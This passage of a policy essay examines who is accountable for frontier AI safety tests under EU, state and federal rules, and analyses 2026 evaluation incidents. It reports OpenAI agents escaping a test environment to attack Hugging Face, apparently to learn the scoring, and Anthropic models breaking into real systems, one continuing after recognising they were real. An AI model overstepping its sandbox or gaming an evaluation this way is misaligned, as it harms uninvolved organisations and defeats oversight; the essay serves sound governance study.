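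Signatories choose their own tests within limits. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, often requires them to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is correct in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere) and reproducibility (others can repeat the test). A maze puzzle is easy to repeat and to score correctly, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can attack a company's network, so a developer that relied on it to assess that risk would meet its duty to test but still break the Code.

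The AI Office could notice this before the release. Signatories must send it a Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, at senior management level where appropriate. The AI Office could therefore ask which manager was responsible for the company's cyber testing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the company must update the report as risks change after release. The company must also use what it learns from monitoring to correct its risk analysis, and report serious incidents. BCLP gives deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

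Appendix 3 also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exemptions. One applies if the company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that this depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. This is a weakness because a badly chosen benchmark could make two models look alike, and the company could then skip the outside testing that might have revealed the problem.

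The other exemption is for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. They are expected to search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and to account for the extra uncertainty of going without an evaluator when they judge the risk. The exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But a company that offers evaluators four days and a narrow brief may get no applicants, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms of the offer.

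Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. The AI Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require a company to correct a breach, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine it for breaking the rules intentionally or through negligence. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

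Of the laws in the table, the EU's comes closest to holding someone accountable for a badly chosen test. For the maze puzzle, the Commission could point to the many better cyber tests that the developer ignored. It would be harder to fault a developer for choosing a weak test for scheming, because experts have not agreed on what a good one looks like.

### Illinois and New York

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties start a year later.

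The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The developer defines the thresholds and chooses how to test for them, so a developer whose framework names the maze puzzle as its cyber test complies by running that puzzle.

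The yearly audit would probably not change this. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any significant deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor also recommends improvements, but only to how the developer ensures compliance. An auditor who thinks the puzzle is useless has no duty to say so. But the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so critics could raise the point themselves.

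The Illinois law offers one indirect way to penalise a bad test. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that cites the maze puzzle as proof that its model cannot help attackers arguably does so. The law excuses statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so the state's attorney general would have to show that the developer did not believe its claim or that the belief was unreasonable. An internal message in which an engineer called the puzzle worthless would help prove this.

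Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and they are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the audit rule covers. People harmed by a model cannot sue for a violation of this law, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

Illinois also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if they report it to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law would not protect an employee who told an outside evaluator such as METR that a test was badly designed, so it would not settle a dispute like the one over the dismissals at OpenAI.

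New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day as the Illinois law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's frontier AI law, which also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill (2026) gives the same maximum penalties as in Illinois. The act does not require an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

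New York may still have more influence over the choice of tests. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to carry out the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The legislature's statement of intent, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, links safety to developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The office might use its powers to specify what a careful assessment includes. If it does not, developers in New York will be as free to rely on the maze puzzle as those in Illinois.

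### California's rules for the people who check

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about the people who check AI systems. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will approve "independent verification organizations". By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for approving them and procedures for suspending them. Each applicant must state which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

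An official can therefore examine a verification body's tests before the body assesses anyone. The agency could reject an applicant that proposed to judge cyber risk with the maze puzzle alone. It could also withdraw approval later, because the procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards and of conduct that casts doubt on a body's competence. This holds the verification body accountable for a bad choice of tests, but not the developer.

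The law does not require any company to hire a verification body, so a developer that dislikes one body's demanding tests can choose a more lenient one or none at all. However, the law's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a clear message that California is "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

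A developer's main reason to hire an auditor may be the risk of a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court must treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive. The developer could use the audit to show that it took care, and the victim could reply that the audit tested for the wrong things. A judge or jury would then have to consider whether the choice of tests was reasonable, but only after the harm had occurred.

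AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits whether a company has the controls that state law requires for an AI system will have to register from January 2029. The auditor must state the scope of the audit, any part of that scope it did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. It must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency must give an auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision before removing it from the register.

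These rules would make it harder to present a narrow audit as a complete one. They would also prevent a firm that had designed a developer's safety tests from auditing those tests. But auditors need to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and many AI risks have none yet.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

Congress has been considering the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that would create federal oversight of frontier AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) lists a testing requirement among the duties the bill would place on large developers. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors had circulated seven weeks earlier, according to a forum post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

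Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, argued for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. One set of rules would be easier for developers to follow, but a weak national standard could replace stronger state ones. Illinois has partly guarded against this. It will let developers comply by following a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least roughly as strict as its own.

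The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it there in September. For now, the main national commitment is the voluntary White House accord. A company that kept its pledge by hiring an outside evaluator to run the maze puzzle would face criticism at most.

### When a test harms outsiders

Those laws mainly cover harm that testing fails to prevent, but in 2026 several tests caused harm themselves. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

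The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The tests took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. In each one, the model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine.

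Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed and configured the test | OpenAI ran it as an internal evaluation | Irregular provided the environment, and Anthropic wrote the instructions that ruled out internet access |
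| Who authorised it | OpenAI | Anthropic, which names no individual |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, which disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July. The earliest incidents dated from April |
| Who told the victims | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Anthropic, which contacted the organisations on 27 July but could reach only two of them at first |
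| Who accepted blame | OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were probably responsible | Anthropic blamed "many factors" but is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| What changed | OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations, then promised more monitoring and stricter checks on contractors |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's August 2026 coverage. Axios reported the pause in training the same month.

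The three models Anthropic was testing behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs, all against the same company, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 suspected early on that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. Code it published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

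Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how they began, because no model set out to escape and each had false information about where it was. It is a less accurate description of what Opus 4.7 did after working out where it really was. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. Anthropic also suggests that its newer models may respond better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence.

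The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and would probably never have learned of them if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted the search. Anthropic also told the operators of the public software registry that Mythos 5 had used. Its account does not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the code, or of the thousands of targets that the research model scanned. The account describes Anthropic helping the affected organisations with repairs but does not mention compensation.

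Anthropic commits to making repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a phrase that leaves open how much of the responsibility the company thinks it actually has. Anthropic links this commitment to a "blameless" approach to investigating accidents, which is common in engineering because people report mistakes more readily if they don't expect punishment. This approach helps find causes, but a company whose data was taken may also want to know who will pay for the damage.

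### Irregular's other client and its response

In a similar incident, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company's systems during a security test. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by its contractor, Irregular, which gave the model unintended internet access. Anthropic, by contrast, had described a misunderstanding for which both sides shared some responsibility.

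Both descriptions could be accurate, because the two companies may have made different arrangements with Irregular. The contracts and the messages between the companies would show who agreed to check the connection. Without those records, outsiders must rely on statements from companies that each have an interest in the answer.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes a brief public post in which Irregular called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem". Anthropic says Irregular worked closely with it on the review and was conducting its own investigation. Closer cooperation would presumably have helped, since the two firms had different beliefs about a basic fact, but the post leaves unclear which of them should have checked it. If Irregular publishes the results of its investigation, the most useful detail would be what each client had asked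 for in writing.

### A test run by a government

Government evaluators can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute did 122 runs with live internet access, and its testing reached real people and organisations. Unlike Anthropic, the institute knew about the internet connection, so it had to decide beforehand how much risk to strangers the results would justify. Anthropic thought there was no such risk.

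Laws written for developers do not suit this case well. The institute does not sell models, so a fine based on turnover would make little sense, and its managers would not personally pay a fine that one part of the government owed to another. However, the institute is part of a government department, so if members of Parliament know about the test, they can question the minister in charge, who must explain the decision to the public.

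Before such a test, the institute could ask a reviewer outside the testing team to approve the plan, much as a hospital's ethics committee approves a drug trial. The owners of websites that an AI agent visits have not consented to the test, so the reviewer would need a stricter standard than for volunteers. The reviewer could, for instance, allow an agent to read public pages but require a person to approve any message it sends.

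### How the new laws would treat these cases

The Illinois law was not yet in force in the summer of 2026. Once it takes effect, developers will have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. Three of the four definitions of such an incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so those three would not cover another theft of a few hundred rows of data.

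The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open and did not deceive the company, so their actions would probably not qualify. OpenAI's models broke through the isolation, so theirs is a closer case, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. IRMI quotes a nearly identical definition from New York's law.

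The 72-hour limit also starts when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic identified all three of its cases on a Friday and began contacting the victims the following Monday, which would have been about fast enough, but the first intrusions had happened in April. A deadline of this kind penalises a company that finds a problem and keeps quiet but not one that never looks, which could give a company worried about bad publicity a reason not to look.

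Irregular would also fall outside most of these rules. Illinois places its duties on developers, and AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that state law requires, not hacking exercises that measure a model's skill. A victim could still sue either company for negligence. To win, the victim would have to show what the company should have done differently, and most of the evidence would be in the company's logs. A rule requiring testers to keep those logs and give victims the relevant parts would help victims more than a higher fine.

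### Should the developer be responsible?

The main argument for placing the duty on the developer is that it controls the test. It decides that the test is worth running, supplies the model and chooses whether to switch off the model's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions. Anthropic says these would have blocked what happened. The developer also profits from the release that the test is meant to support, and usually has more money than its contractor to compensate victims.

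American courts already follow a similar principle in other fields. A company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence, but it can be if the work is inherently dangerous. Someone who hires a demolition firm to blow up a building can't avoid all responsibility to the neighbours by pointing to the contract. It is uncertain whether a court would consider a hacking test with the safeguards off inherently dangerous. Before 2026 most people would probably have said it wasn't, because they assumed the model could not leave the test environment.

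The developer can find out whether a contractor's test machine can reach the internet even if the contractor keeps the details of its test network secret, and it can refuse to supply a model until the contractor lets it check. This responds to the objection that the developer may be unable to check what it would be answerable for.

Another objection is that developers would respond by moving their tests in-house. This would avoid misunderstandings with contractors, but the public would lose an independent source of evidence, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that in-house tests can go wrong too. The duty should therefore be the same whether or not a developer uses a contractor, so that developers gain no legal advantage from testing in-house.

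### Should the contractor be responsible?

The contractor built the environment, so it is best placed to know whether the machines are connected to the internet. A contractor with several clients can also protect all of them by correcting one mistake. Anthropic and Meta each had an incident in tests with Irregular, and if the same weakness caused both, a proper check at Irregular would have done more good than a separate check at either client.

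However, the contractor may not know how capable an unreleased model is. A network that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, and the developer may be the only one with reason to suspect this. Small firms may also be unable to pay for serious damage. If they bore the whole risk, they might stop offering realistic tests, or go bankrupt after one accident and leave the victims uncompensated. A rule that applied only to contractors also would not have helped Hugging Face if OpenAI had run the test alone.

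### Sharing the responsibility

A third possibility is to hold both companies responsible, but the amount the victim recovers can depend on how liability is divided. Suppose a test causes $2 million of damage, and a court finds the developer 60% at fault and the contractor 40%, but the contractor has only $300,000. If each company owes only its own share, the victim gets $1.2 million from the developer and $300,000 from the contractor, and loses the remaining $500,000. Under joint liability, the victim can claim the full $2 million from the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the contractor.

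Someone has to bear the missing $500,000, and joint liability places it on the developer, which then pays $1.7 million although its share of the fault was $1.2 million. That seems unfair to the developer, but the developer chose the contractor and could have required it to carry insurance, while the victim had no say in the test and may not have known about it.

The same reasoning also supports making testers pay for damage to outsiders even when nobody was careless, so that victims would not have to prove a mistake using evidence that the tester holds. This might discourage safety testing, but the cost would be bearable at the scale of Anthropic's incidents. Paying each of the three organisations a hypothetical $1 million would have cost about $21 for each of the 141,006 runs. But one attack on a hospital or a power grid could cost far more, so testers would need insurance, and an insurer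 would probably want to inspect the test environment first.

Shared responsibility can also make people less careful, because each side assumes the other has checked. Suppose an engineer overlooks an open internet connection 10% of the time. If an engineer from each company checks separately, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only 1% of the time. If one engineer trusts the other's report instead, the figure remains 10%. The contract should therefore require a separate check by each company and name the person who will do each one.

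Reading the logs afterwards is a poor substitute for checking beforehand that the test machine can't reach the internet. Only 6 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, so a reviewer who picked runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Automated searches are faster, but unless they run during the test, they also find the break-in after it has happened. An engineer from Irregular and one from Anthropic could each try to open an outside website from the test machine and start the exercise only if both attempts failed, which would be much quicker.
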